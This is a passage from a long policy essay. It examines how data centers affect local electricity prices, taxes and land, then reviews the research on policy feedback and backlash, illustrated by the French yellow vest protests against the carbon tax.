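- Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Growth?*, found that the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 raised average prices by 2.7% and residential prices by 2.1%. The average increase was 5.6% at utilities owned by investors.
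- Yue and Zeng found an increase of about 5%, but only in areas where a utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect.
- Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania estimated that data centers added between 2020 and 2025 raised residential prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour and industrial prices by $5.40, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*. The residential increase is 0.17 cents per kWh. That is about 1% of the 18.31 cents in the government's preliminary figure for July 2026, which EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports.

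These results conflict less than they seem to. Watten and colleagues compared whole states, where a data center's payments can be spread over millions of customers, while Yue and Zeng looked at small areas that may have had to build new equipment. Meeks and colleagues found smaller increases where the utility made better use of equipment it already had. The past effect on a typical household's bill therefore seems to have been between a modest saving and an increase of about 5%.

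The future effect could be worse because the new facilities are much larger and spare capacity is running out. Meta's campus in Louisiana needs about 2.2 gigawatts of power, roughly twice the peak use of New Orleans, and $3 billion of new power plants, lines and other equipment, according to Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025). Watten and colleagues warn that limits on supply could reverse their result. Virginia's legislative auditors similarly said in 2024 that household bills could rise if regulators don't change how they set rates, according to Rutgers (2026).

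Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled what would happen if companies built all 371 data center projects announced in Texas by 2030. In one representative case, household electricity costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh. About two-thirds of the increase came from wholesale prices, which rise for everyone in the market when extra demand brings more expensive power plants into use. Charging data centers for their own power lines would therefore address only part of the increase. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents in the model.

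Households far from any data center can also pay some of the costs. The PJM grid serves 65 million people in 13 states. Its cost of securing power supplies rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase, according to Brookings. A host county pays only a small part of that increase, but CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026) reports on a study in which poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of data centers' energy costs.

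### Water, noise and land

Many data centers use water for cooling. A large one can consume hundreds of thousands to millions of gallons a day, according to Ma. In their revised paper, Alvarez and colleagues found sustained increases in the water that public suppliers withdrew in counties where data centers grew. Whether this hurts anyone depends on how much water the county has to spare. NYU Tandon's researchers found that water shortages had less influence on where developers built than power, IT workers or fast internet did.

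There is much less evidence on noise. Cooling equipment runs all day, and backup generators add noise and exhaust. Hicks mentions preliminary work in Northern Virginia that reported higher noise levels, but the county studies of jobs and prices don't measure noise. The harm would barely change a county average anyway, because it falls on a few hundred neighbors.

A 1,000-acre data center campus may take up a small fraction of a rural county but most of the land one family farms. A farmer who owns the land can sell it at a high price or refuse, while a farmer who rents it may simply lose it.

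### What tax breaks cost

Governments often give up part of the revenue that makes hosting a data center worthwhile, mainly in two ways. A property tax abatement reduces what the company pays to the county, schools and other local bodies. A sales tax exemption lets the company buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax, and most of that loss usually falls on the state.

*Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites a calculation by the research group Good Jobs First that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Spread over about 31 million Texans, that is roughly $105 each, so a rural county of 20,000 people would bear about $2.1 million whether or not it had a data center. Virginia's exemption cost an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year.

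Those figures are the true cost only if the companies would have come without the exemption. If a company would otherwise have built in another state, the state gave up tax it would never have received. Evaluators for Georgia call this the "but for" question, and their latest answer differs significantly from the one they gave in 2022, when the exemption was too new to have a track record.

Bahar and Wright think many incentives are poorly targeted. State incentives amount to about 2% of construction investment in counties with hyperscale data centers, which is probably too little to change many decisions about where to build. They amount to 62% in counties with colocation centers, where they may well matter, but those centers bring fewer jobs.

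### An illustration: a county of 20,000 people

The following county is invented, but some of its numbers come from the studies above. It has 20,000 people in 8,000 households, and each household uses 12,000 kWh of electricity a year. At 18.31 cents per kWh, that costs $2,197. A company builds a data center on these terms:

- The facility has a taxable value of $1 billion, and the property tax rate is 1%, so the full tax is $10 million a year.
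- It has 80 permanent jobs. County residents get 40 of them and earn $25,000 a year more than they did before.
- The county spends an extra $500,000 a year on roads, fire protection and other services.
- There are no other new jobs, in line with Yue and Zeng's finding for less populous counties.
- Electricity prices rise by 2.1%, as in Meeks and colleagues' estimate for households, or by 5%, as in Yue and Zeng's. That adds $46 or $110 to a household's yearly bill.

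The 40 workers gain a total of $1 million a year in raises whatever the tax terms. The table excludes those raises and shows, for the county as a whole, yearly tax revenue minus the cost of extra services and the increase in household bills.

| Property tax terms | Tax paid to the county | Result if bills rise 2.1% | Result if bills rise 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement | $10 million | +$9.1 million | +$8.6 million |
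| 90% abatement | $1 million | +$0.1 million | −$0.4 million |
| Full abatement | $0 | −$0.9 million | −$1.4 million |

With no tax abatement, the average household gains more than $1,000 a year, as long as the county uses the tax revenue to lower taxes or improve services. With a full abatement, it loses between about $110 and $170 a year. The household breaks even at an abatement of about 91% if electricity bills rise by 2.1%, and about 86% if they rise by 5%. The tax agreement therefore matters far more here than the difference in electricity prices.

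The averages also don't show how the gains and losses are distributed. In the last row, 40 households are $25,000 a year better off and nearly everyone else is slightly worse off. The table leaves out lost sleep and property value, which could cost a household beside the cooling fans much more than $170 a year.

A 90% abatement on a $10 million annual tax bill may leave a county better off than having no data center, but it costs the county $9 million a year if the company would have come anyway and paid in full. Officials may have no way to know whether it would have, since they are negotiating with one company, often in secret and in competition with other counties. An abatement that expires after ten years is a better deal for the county if the data center is still open then and its aging equipment is still worth taxing.

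A county can also lose the tax revenue without granting an abatement. West Virginia's HB 2014 sends most of the property tax from these projects to the state, so a company could pay in full and still leave its host county with revenue closer to the second row than the first.

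## How can a policy turn people against itself?

In the invented county above, a full tax abatement left the average household up to about $170 a year worse off. Many losses of that size have no political consequences. Whether a loss has any depends partly on the policy that caused it, which affects whether people can see the loss, whom they can blame, and whether they can act together. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effect of an existing policy on later politics, and so on the policy's own survival.

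The idea goes back to E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist who wrote in a 1935 book about tariffs that "new policies create a new politics." A tariff makes some manufacturers richer, and they can spend part of the money lobbying to keep the tariff. For decades, though, most researchers treated laws as the outcome of political fights and paid little attention to the fights that laws started. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) drew together the work that had begun to change this, and distinguished effects that work through money and incentives from those that work through information. People who receive a pension have a benefit to defend, and they also learn from it what the government does for them and which politicians to thank.

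### How Social Security got its defenders

The standard example is Social Security, the federal pension program that the United States created in 1935. It had few beneficiaries in its early years, and during the Second World War the officials who ran it had to protect it from cuts. Pensioners later took over much of its defense, partly because the program had equipped them to do so. The program gave older Americans steadier incomes and let them retire, which left them more time for politics. It also gave them a common interest that parties and lobby groups could appeal to.

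In a 2003 book, the political scientist Andrea Campbell found that older Americans sent a surge of letters to elected officials when politicians proposed cutting Social Security and Medicare (public health insurance for older people) in the 1980s and 1990s. No other age group did this, and the letters helped defeat the cuts. Poorer pensioners, who depend most on Social Security, were more likely than richer ones to vote or write letters with it in mind, although richer people usually take part more in politics.

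The main lobby for older Americans, AARP, grew partly by selling insurance that covered what government health programs left out. Pierson notes that this gave people a reason to join even if they had no interest in lobbying.

Social Security is also hard to replace because, since 1939, workers' contributions have funded the pensions of people already retired. Moving to private savings accounts would require one generation of workers to pay twice, for their parents' retirement and for their own. Pierson thinks this helps explain why President Reagan couldn't restructure the system. In Britain, frequent changes of government in the 1960s and 1970s had kept a similar scheme from maturing, so Margaret Thatcher faced a much smaller double payment and moved many people toward private pensions.

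Social Security had unusual advantages, however. It pays large, regular sums to people who feel they have earned the money by paying in, and most of the public considers them deserving. Other programs have had weaker effects. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to offer places in Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, so researchers could compare similar people who did and didn't get an offer. The offer raised turnout by about 7% in that year's presidential election, but the effect soon faded. The 1996 reform of cash welfare gave voters the time limits and work requirements they had said they wanted, but it didn't make them warmer toward welfare or toward the Democrats, who held the presidency.

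Galvin and Thurston's *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* (2017) warns politicians not to assume that a program will create its own supporters. Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* similarly argues that a law's effect on politics depends on its design, what officeholders want and the fights that continue after it passes.

### Three ways a policy can undo itself

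Self-undermining feedback occurs when a policy creates opponents or weakens its supporters. In a 2015 article, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways this can happen.

Organized groups may turn against a policy when it costs them more than they expected. Leah Stokes, who studied American states' clean energy laws, found that fossil fuel companies and electric utilities had underestimated some of them. Even professional lobbyists misjudged the laws' effects, because the laws were complicated and few places had tried anything like them. When the companies realized the laws would raise their costs and threaten their existing power plants, they campaigned to weaken them and succeeded in several states.

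Politicians who oppose a law also have good reason to publicize every loss it causes, because most people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing. *Unraveling from Within?* (Oberlander and Weaver, 2015) examines how this tactic worked against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law.

Obama had promised that people who liked their insurance plans could keep them under the Affordable Care Act. But in the fall of 2013, insurers canceled many of the plans that about 5% of Americans had been buying directly from them. Some of the people affected could get subsidized coverage instead, but opponents could now quote the broken promise. They cited real losses like these alongside invented threats, such as "death panels" that would supposedly decide who got care. The number of uninsured people fell by about 9 to 12 million in the first year of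 the law's main coverage provisions, but in March 2015 more Americans still opposed the law (47%) than favored it (40%).

Oberlander and Weaver also report that opinion shifted easily on the rule requiring larger employers to offer insurance. Support rose when pollsters mentioned that most large employers already did so, and fell substantially when told that some might cut workers to part-time. A poll taken before opponents start campaigning against a rule may therefore be a poor guide to how much support it will have afterwards.

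The third mechanism is a wider range of alternatives. People may put up with a bad policy for years because they can't see what would replace it. Discontent with American health insurance was already long-standing when President Clinton's reform plan failed in 1994. In 2006, Massachusetts expanded coverage with support from both parties, which gave national reformers a model to copy. Republicans had no such model when they tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017. They couldn't agree on a replacement that would let 20 million or more people keep their coverage, and the attempt narrowly failed.

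Self-undermining feedback is rarely enough on its own to change a policy, according to Oberlander and Weaver. Opponents may have to wait until their allies hold power, and in a system like the American one, where a bill can be blocked at many stages, an unpopular policy can last a long time. Congress did remove some of the least popular parts of the Affordable Care Act, though the expansion of coverage survived. It cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero in 2017, and in 2019 it repealed taxes on medical devices and on expensive health plans. The device tax was an easy target because it raised only about $29 billion over ten years and device manufacturers lobbied hard against it.

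### How Europe cooled on biofuels

The European Union also eventually reduced its support for biofuels, which are fuels made from crops and other organic matter. Political scientist Grace Skogstad traced the policy's history and found that it began with a broad coalition. Farmers gained a new market, manufacturers gained an industry and environmental groups hoped to replace oil. In 2009 the EU set a target for renewable sources to supply 10% of transport energy by 2020, with most of that expected to come from biofuels.

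Evidence then built up that growing fuel on farmland could raise food prices and lead farmers elsewhere to clear land for crops. Parts of the coalition turned against the policy. In 2015 the EU decided that biofuels from food crops could count toward the target only up to 7% of transport energy. It kept supporting biofuels because farmers and manufacturers still had a stake in the policy.

Biofuels lost support mainly because former allies learned more about them, and the change took years. A policy can therefore undermine itself without mass protest. The balance between supporters and opponents can also shift long after a law passes, so a quiet first few years are weak evidence that a policy is safe.

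### Seeing the cost and finding someone to blame

People are more likely to turn against a policy if they can trace a loss to it. Pierson's two tests of traceability are whether people can link an outcome to a policy, and whether they can link the policy to someone they can credit or blame. He took the idea from Douglas Arnold, who studied how members of Congress avoid blame.

The two tests can give different results. When the American savings and loan industry collapsed in the 1980s, taxpayers could see that government policy had cost them a fortune, but the legislative history was so tangled that hardly anyone could tell which politicians to punish. Shoppers who pay more because of a tariff usually have no reason to connect the price with trade policy, while the manufacturer it protects sees the connection immediately.

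People also have to notice the outcome, which is easier if it is large, happens all at once, and affects people who know each other. Homeowners around a toxic dump will talk to each other about it, while people scattered across a country who lose their disability payments probably won't.

By these standards, a data center's noise is easy to trace because it comes from a building that neighbors can see. Much of the data center's effect on electricity prices is harder to trace, since it reaches neighbors indirectly, through the wholesale market. In Arnold's theory, each extra step between cause and effect makes a political response less likely.

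Politicians can shorten or lengthen these chains. They want voters to see quickly where benefits come from and slowly, if ever, where costs come from. One way is to schedule the benefits early and the costs late. By the time the costs arrive, people have grown used to the benefits and may have organized to defend them. The decision behind the costs is old by then, and some of the officials who made it have left. The people who lose have also had years to adjust, which is why governments that raise the pension age often delay the change for a decade or more.

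The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 expanded health benefits for older Americans, funded by charges on them, with the better-off paying most. It followed the opposite schedule, with high, visible charges starting immediately and some benefits coming later. Even people who would have gained overall were confused about the financing, and Congress repealed most of the law in 1989. The Affordable Care Act followed the recommended order for some of its benefits, such as letting young adults stay on their parents' insurance until age 26, but it still faced years of trouble. Good timing seems to help a policy last, but it can't overcome a determined and well-organized opposition party.

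Taxes show the same pattern. Pierson cites research suggesting that governments can collect more from indirect taxes, which people barely notice in prices, than from income taxes, which they can see on a pay slip. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik, 2019) lists low-visibility taxes among the ways to prevent a revolt.

Hiding the government's role also has drawbacks. The rule on young adults' insurance was popular and widely used, but it didn't increase voter turnout among the young, perhaps because they credited their parents and a private insurer. Hiding costs can damage legitimacy too, because people who discover a cost years later may object to the concealment as well as the cost itself.

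Some rules affect people every day in ways they can easily trace to the government. In the 1970s, the US government required that new cars not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers encountered the rule each time they started the car and knew it came from the government, much as French drivers knew the source of the fuel tax increase that led to the yellow vest protests. Congress banned the requirement in 1974, even though seat belts save lives and the people complaining were the ones the rule protected.

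### When the losers organize

Patashnik treats policy backlash as an extreme case of self-undermining feedback. It can start with a material loss or with the belief that a policy fails to respect a group's values or standing, as with white resentment after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. A rule may therefore provoke a backlash among people who suffer no material loss from it.

People who lose from a policy need both a motive and the means to fight it. American business had both in the 1970s, according to Pierson, who draws on the political scientist David Vogel. The new regulations of the period covered many industries at once, so executives who had previously had little in common now shared a problem. They formed or revived national lobbies such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce. Most AI safety rules bind only a few firms, which gives the rest of the business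 world less reason to join a fight against them.

Patashnik adds in later work that grassroots anger and elite organizing usually occur together. Protesters need politicians, donors or broadcasters who will take them seriously, and those allies need real public anger to draw on. He suggests examining both in each case, along with whether the political system gives opponents an opening, such as a split among leaders.

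Medicaid offers some evidence that policies can mobilize their opponents. In states that expanded the program under the Affordable Care Act, turnout rose among Republicans who opposed the law as well as among Democrats, who mostly approved of it.

Vesla Weaver, another political scientist, warns against treating backlash as automatic. Many groups that feel threatened by a policy never react, and some apparent reactions begin with politicians. Weaver's study of American crime policy found that opponents of civil rights, after losing that fight, took up crime as a political issue and tied it to fears about unrest in Black neighborhoods. Weaver calls this "frontlash." A politician's campaign against a law therefore doesn't prove that voters were already angry about it.

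To see how common backlashes are, Patashnik coded 1,932 New York Times articles on domestic policy from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash". The count was highest in 1964 (171 articles) and 1966 (131), followed by 2017, 2016 and 2019. In the 1960s the articles were mostly about civil rights, while by the 2010s they also covered health care, trade, immigration and many other issues. He attributes the spread to closer competition between more polarized parties, rapid social change and a federal government that is active in more areas. The count measures how often one newspaper used a word, so a high number could reflect large revolts or just a fashionable label.

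Ordinary disagreement also turns some people against policies. In the United States, Britain and Canada, the public tends to want less spending after the government spends more, and more after it spends less, a pattern researchers compare to a thermostat. A drop of a few points in support for a rule soon after it passes may reflect only this pattern.

### Places that feel ignored

In a 2018 article about the revenge of "places that don't matter," the economic geographer Andrés Rodríguez-Pose examined where this kind of opposition arises. For years, economists and officials had argued that growth comes from big cities, and that people elsewhere should move there or wait for the gains to spread. Many people in declining industrial towns and rural regions couldn't move or didn't want to. According to Rodríguez-Pose, they responded by voting for Brexit, for Donald Trump and for populist candidates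 in Austria and France. He argues that long decline mattered more than poverty, and that the reaction came from places that had once been better off.

Rodríguez-Pose and two colleagues later tested the argument using votes for parties opposed to European integration in more than 63,000 electoral districts across the EU. Support for those parties was higher where the local economy and industry had declined over a long period, especially where fewer people had jobs and the workforce was less educated. Because the study compares districts, it can't show whether the people who voted this way were the ones whose prospects had declined.

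Between 2007 and 2012, Katherine Cramer, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, sat in on the conversations of 39 groups in 27 communities across the state, in places such as gas stations and diners where people met regularly. Rural residents complained that decision makers in the cities ignored them, that they didn't get their fair share of public money, and that city people misunderstood and looked down on them. Place resentment is the belief that people who make decisions elsewhere ignore, underfund or look down on one's area.

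The complaint about money was doubtful. Cramer found little evidence that rural counties got less public spending per resident than urban ones, although the same amount may buy less where people live far apart. People can therefore hold a belief like this, and let it influence their votes, even when spending figures don't support it.

People in the groups also tended to see public employees, even local teachers, as city people living off their taxes. Many supported Governor Scott Walker, who cut public employees' bargaining rights in 2011. They believed more government would mean more money for somebody else, so they preferred less of it, even in places that depended heavily on public services.

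This is one way anger over a particular decision could turn into opposition to rules in general, a step that Tucker County's revolt does not explain. Cramer's evidence is good for showing how people reason but much weaker for showing how many reason that way. Regulars at a morning coffee group are not a random sample, and for part of the study Wisconsin was in a fierce fight over its public employees.

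### Robots and the radical right

Several researchers have looked for a link between new technology and votes for the radical right, meaning parties that combine nationalism with hostility to immigration. Most have studied industrial robots. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig examined voters in 13 Western European countries from 1999 to 2015. They couldn't rely on voters' current jobs to identify who was threatened by robots, because someone who had already lost a factory job to a robot would be recorded as a cleaner or as unemployed.

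Researchers estimated which occupation each person would probably have had in the job market before robots arrived, based on characteristics such as education and age. They measured each person's exposure to robots by combining that estimate with how easy the occupation was to automate and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with more exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to global trade. They also found that comparing regions hides much of the effect, because robots benefit some people and hurt others in the same town.

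Carl Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that support for Trump in the 2016 US presidential election was higher in local labor markets with more exposure to robots, after accounting for other explanations such as trade. They estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure to robots hadn't grown in the preceding years. Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, so a small shift in votes would have changed the result, and many other factors could have caused one.

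Computers may have different effects from robots. Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll followed British workers between 1997 and 2017 and compared them by how much their industries invested in digital technology. Workers with middle and high levels of education gained from this investment, and those who gained became more likely to vote and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll call these workers "ordinary winners". They help stabilize politics, but studies of the left-behind tend to miss them. AI's political effects may depend on whether it affects workers as robots have or as office computers have, and on which workers it affects in each way.

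The radical right parties in the robot studies campaigned on immigration, borders and the EU, and few proposed to restrict automation, so most of their voters were not voting against robots. Economic losses may have made people readier to support these parties, but party leaders strongly influenced what those people blamed. A technology can therefore contribute to a populist vote without causing a backlash against the technology or the rules on it.

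### Is it the place or the people?

Rural areas and old industrial towns have more older people and fewer graduates than big cities, so what looks like resentment caused by where people live may simply reflect who lives there. Rahsaan Maxwell tested this for attitudes to immigration, which differ sharply between European cities and the countryside. He used a survey covering many European countries, along with Swiss and German studies that interview the same people year after year, including after they move. Living in a large city did little to change people's views. Cities were friendlier to immigration mainly because people who already held favourable views, or were likely to, had ended up there.

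This is strong evidence against the idea that a place forms its residents' opinions, at least on immigration. It is weaker evidence against the claim that place affects whether they act. Voters elect representatives by district, so opponents of a policy who live close together can win seats that the same number of people spread across a country could not. Neighbors can also organize more easily. Cramer's groups were angry on behalf of their communities, and people can feel that anger whatever brought them there.

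The distinction matters more for remedies, because if education and age explain most of the urban-rural gap in opinion, a new factory or a grant to the county may not change people's views. In that case, a retired machinist in Pittsburgh could also be as receptive to a campaign against a rule as a similar voter in the countryside. Researchers will miss this if they compare only urban and rural averages.

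### When to expect a backlash

Nobody has measured how much each of the following conditions counts, and a backlash probably doesn't need all of them. Drivers brought down the seat belt rule without any sense that their region was being slighted. But the research gives reason to expect a backlash against a policy when:

- It costs people money, convenience or standing in a way they notice, as a ban on driving an older car into Milan would.
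- They can connect the cost to the policy and name someone responsible.
- The cost comes before the benefit, or the benefit goes to other people.
- The losers have an organization, or live or work close enough together to form one.
- A politician or party stands to gain from their complaint and has a way to act on it, through an election, a court or a legislature.
- Opponents can point to a workable alternative, which may just be the way things were before.
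- The losers already believe that the people making the rules ignore or look down on their area.

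## Why did carbon taxes set off revolts?

French drivers faced most of these conditions at once in 2018. A carbon tax raises the price of gasoline, diesel, natural gas and heating oil in proportion to the carbon dioxide they give off, which gives people a reason to burn less. France introduced one in 2014 at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide, raised it to €44.60 by 2018 and planned to reach €86.20 by 2022. The remaining increase would have added roughly 9 cents to a liter of gasoline and 11 cents to a liter of diesel. The government was also raising a separate tax on diesel to match the one on gasoline.

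Douenne, an economist at the University of Amsterdam, estimates that the carbon tax increases between 2016 and 2018 took 2.6 times as large a share of income from the poorest tenth of households as from the richest tenth. Over the same period, the government cut taxes on labor and capital instead of returning the revenue to everyone, and those cuts mainly benefited people with high incomes.

Most people outside Paris also couldn't avoid the tax by taking a train or bus. Public transport's share of commuting is 45% in Paris, about 15% in Lyon and Lille, and lower in most other cities, according to *The origins of the gilets jaunes movement* (Boyer, Delemotte and colleagues, 2020). The government had given drivers another grievance on July 1, 2018, by cutting the speed limit on secondary roads from 90 to 80 kilometers per hour. In an Ifop (2018) poll that January, 71% of respondents opposed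 the plan. Opposition was 78% in rural areas and 58% in greater Paris.

### From a petition to a retreat

In May 2018 a motorist, Priscillia Ludosky, started an online petition for lower fuel prices. On October 10, with fuel prices near their peak, Éric Drouet and Bruno Lefevre called on Facebook for a national blockade. Supporters adopted the yellow safety vest that French drivers must keep in their cars. On November 17, with little involvement from unions or political parties, about 300,000 people, by the Interior Ministry's count, blocked or slowed traffic at roundabouts, toll booths and highway ramps.

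Yellow vest organizers in Alençon, a Normandy town with about 41,000 people in its urban area, studied the road map and realized they could paralyze the town by blocking five roundabouts. On the morning of the blockade, two of the area's main supermarkets closed because customers couldn't reach them, Blavier and Walker (2020) report in *Saisir la dimension spatiale du mouvement des “Gilets jaunes”*. Earlier protests against President Macron's policies had drawn up to several hundred thousand people without changing anything. The yellow vests could do much more economic damage than those protests with small groups spread across the country.

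The violence peaked in Paris on December 1. Three days later Prime Minister Édouard Philippe suspended for six months the tax increases due in January. He also postponed stricter vehicle inspections, froze gas and electricity prices for the winter, and said that no tax was worth endangering national unity (Philippe, *Discours de M. Édouard Philippe, Premier ministre*, 2018). The next day he told lawmakers that the government would abandon the tax if it found no good solutions (Assemblée nationale, *1re séance du 5 décembre 2018*, 2018). Within hours Macron's office announced that he and Philippe wanted the increase removed from the 2019 budget altogether (Mediapart, *In face of continuing protests, Macron finally scraps fuel tax rise*).

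On December 10 Macron offered a further €10 billion package, including a higher minimum wage and tax-free overtime, but the protests continued until the end of spring. The carbon tax stayed at €44.60.

### How rural were the yellow vests?

At most a fifth of the movement's gatherings took place in rural municipalities, though many commentators described it as a revolt of rural France. Blavier and Walker use the French definition of a rural municipality, one with no continuous built-up area of at least 2,000 people. Most of the early blockades were on the outskirts of towns, where the big roundabouts are.

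Where the protesters lived is a better guide to who was angry. Academics interviewed nearly 1,500 of them between November 2018 and April 2019, and Blavier and Walker used the answers to compare protesters' homes with those of the whole population of mainland France:

| Home | Population | Protesters at roundabouts | Protesters at marches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central towns and cities | 32% | 38% | 46% |
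| Suburbs | 37% | 24% | 32% |
| Towns without suburbs | 9% | 14% | 8% |
| Rural municipalities | 23% | 25% | 14% |

Rural residents made up roughly the same share of the protesters at the roundabouts as of the population. People from small, separate towns were more clearly overrepresented, as were people from the outer commuter belt, which includes both small towns and villages. The interviewers worked mostly near universities in big cities, so they probably missed some rural protesters. Even so, the protesters seem to have come more from places within driving distance of a city's jobs and shops than from remote countryside.

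Nearly 90% of the roundabout protesters lived within 20 kilometers of their blockade, and 46% had never protested before. As police cleared the roundabouts from December on, the movement shifted to weekly marches in city centers, where only 29% were first-time protesters. *Enquêter in situ par questionnaire sur une mobilisation en cours* (Beurier, Blavier and colleagues, 2019) describes the participants overall as coming from parts of the lower and middle classes.

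Boyer and colleagues compared how many of the 788 blockades planned for November 17, and how many members of 1,548 Facebook groups, each local area had. Areas with more kilometers of road where the speed limit had been lowered had more of both, even after the researchers controlled for population density, unemployment and votes for Macron. Longer commutes went with more Facebook activity but not more blockades, and the share of diesel cars made no difference. These comparisons measure protest per square kilometer, and some of the results disappear in per-resident measures. They give reason to suspect that anger about the speed limit fed the fuel protests, but they don't show how much.

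The demands also grew beyond driving to include wages, pensions and a greater say in politics. In the winter of 2018–19, many town halls put out notebooks for residents' complaints. *Pouvoir « vivre dignement » une doléance absente de la campagne présidentielle* describes 1,996 of them from Gironde, the area around Bordeaux. The main themes were making a living, public services, a more responsive democracy and a fairer green transition, so at least some of the writers wanted a different climate policy rather than none. Philippe concluded that the French wanted more public services but no new taxes. The rural Wisconsin residents in Cramer's study had a similar complaint about distant decision makers but drew the opposite conclusion about public services.

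### Would giving the money back have worked?

Many economists favor returning carbon tax revenue in equal payments to everyone, known as a tax and dividend. *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) reports a survey of 3,002 French adults about such a plan, conducted in early 2019 while the protests were still going on. The plan would raise the carbon tax by €50 per tonne and pay each adult €110 a year. The increase would add 11 cents to a liter of gasoline, 13 cents to a liter of diesel, 13% to the price of gas for heating and 15% to the price of heating oil.

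Only 10% of respondents approved of the plan and 70% rejected it. The researchers calculated from official surveys of household spending that about 70% of households would have gained money, but only 14% of respondents expected to gain.

Most households come out ahead because richer ones usually buy more fuel, and so pay more of the tax, while every adult gets the same amount back. But two households with the same income can fare very differently. Suppose two couples each receive €220 and drive 15,000 kilometers a year in a diesel car that uses 6.5 liters per 100 kilometers. If they don't cut back, each couple pays €127 more for diesel. One couple lives in a 100-square-meter apartment with electric heating, which the tax doesn't cover. The formula Douenne and Fabre used to predict heating costs adds only about €10 for such a home, so the couple gains about €83. The other couple heats a house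 of the same size with oil, which adds about €231, so they lose about €138.

Douenne found that these differences were much larger within income groups than between them. Even with the dividend, a quarter of the poorest tenth of households would have lost more than the typical household in the richest tenth. Location and type of heating explained part of the variation, but much of it was hard to predict, so a government would struggle to identify and compensate the losers. A yellow vest protester with an old oil boiler and a long commute could have been right to expect a loss.

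Most respondents misjudged how the plan would affect their own finances, though. Douenne and Fabre report in *Online Appendix — Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* that the most common error was to underestimate the household's gain by around €100 a year, adjusted for household size. Only about 20% of respondents thought the plan would benefit poorer households, which would have gained the most on average.

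Only 17% thought it would reduce pollution and fight climate change. This skepticism is less clearly a mistake. Respondents guessed fairly accurately how much drivers would cut back, and the 2020 paper estimates that this would lower French emissions by about 0.8% a year. Someone can doubt that such a cut would do much about climate change without being misinformed.

### Why good news didn't persuade people

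The researchers then tested whether facts would help. They told about two-thirds of respondents, chosen at random, whether a household like theirs would gain or lose, and added that such predictions were right five times out of six. Among people who expected to lose but learned they would probably gain, 70% still expected to lose, 18% came to expect no change and 12% came to expect a gain. By contrast, among people who expected to gain but learned they would probably lose, 81% accepted the prediction, although this group contained only about 30 people.

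People with predicted gains so large that the formula was almost certainly right were just as hard to persuade, so the pessimists probably weren't relying on knowledge of their own homes that the formula missed. Telling respondents that the plan would help the poorest made no measurable difference to whether they believed it. Telling them that scientists considered carbon taxes effective raised belief in the plan's effectiveness by only about five percentage points.

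The 2020 paper attributes much of this resistance to motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept evidence that suits one's existing view and find fault with the rest. Supporters of the yellow vests and opponents of the plan were less likely than others to correct their mistakes. But distrust could produce the same pattern, since the questionnaire presented the plan as something the government was studying, and most of the revenue from the last carbon tax increases had gone to the general budget. People unsure of their costs may also prefer to assume the worst. The abstract of the published article, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), lists distrust, uncertainty and motivated reasoning as possible explanations without favoring any of them.

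Opponents may look for reasons to expect a loss, so a link between pessimism and opposition doesn't prove that pessimism causes opposition. To test whether it does, the researchers needed to vary people's expectations at random. They offered each respondent a second plan that paid the dividend only to people below an income cutoff, set at the 20th, 30th, 40th or 50th percentile. Someone at the 35th percentile was randomly assigned a cutoff at either the 30th percentile, which excluded them, or the 40th, which included them.

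Douenne and Fabre estimated that expecting not to lose from the plan raises the chance of accepting it by about 50 percentage points. They compared how much qualifying for the dividend changed people's expectations with how much it changed their acceptance. To illustrate with invented numbers, if qualifying makes 20 more people in every 100 expect not to lose and 10 more accept the plan, then half of those 20 accept it because of their new expectation. This assumes that qualifying affects acceptance only by changing that expectation. They used the random message about scientists in the same way and estimated that believing the tax would cut emissions raises the chance of acceptance by about 40 points. That estimate is less certain because the message changed few people's beliefs.

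This is good evidence that expecting a loss causes opposition, at least among people whose expectations the cutoff could change. It doesn't show that a government could change everyone else's expectations. There is no similar evidence that beliefs about fairness cause opposition, because the message about the poorest households didn't change those beliefs. So although the 2020 paper estimates that correcting all three beliefs would raise approval to 90%, nobody knows how to correct all three.

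The survey's 10% acceptance rate was probably a low point, since about half of the French accepted an unspecified increase in the carbon tax in other polls taken before and after the movement. Douenne and Fabre suggest that an unfair reform can leave people too pessimistic to accept a fair one later. Their respondents strongly supported public investment and preferred regulations and subsidies to taxes, possibly because the costs are harder to see. Many said they lacked alternatives to driving, such as public transport.

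### Canada paid people back and still dropped the charge

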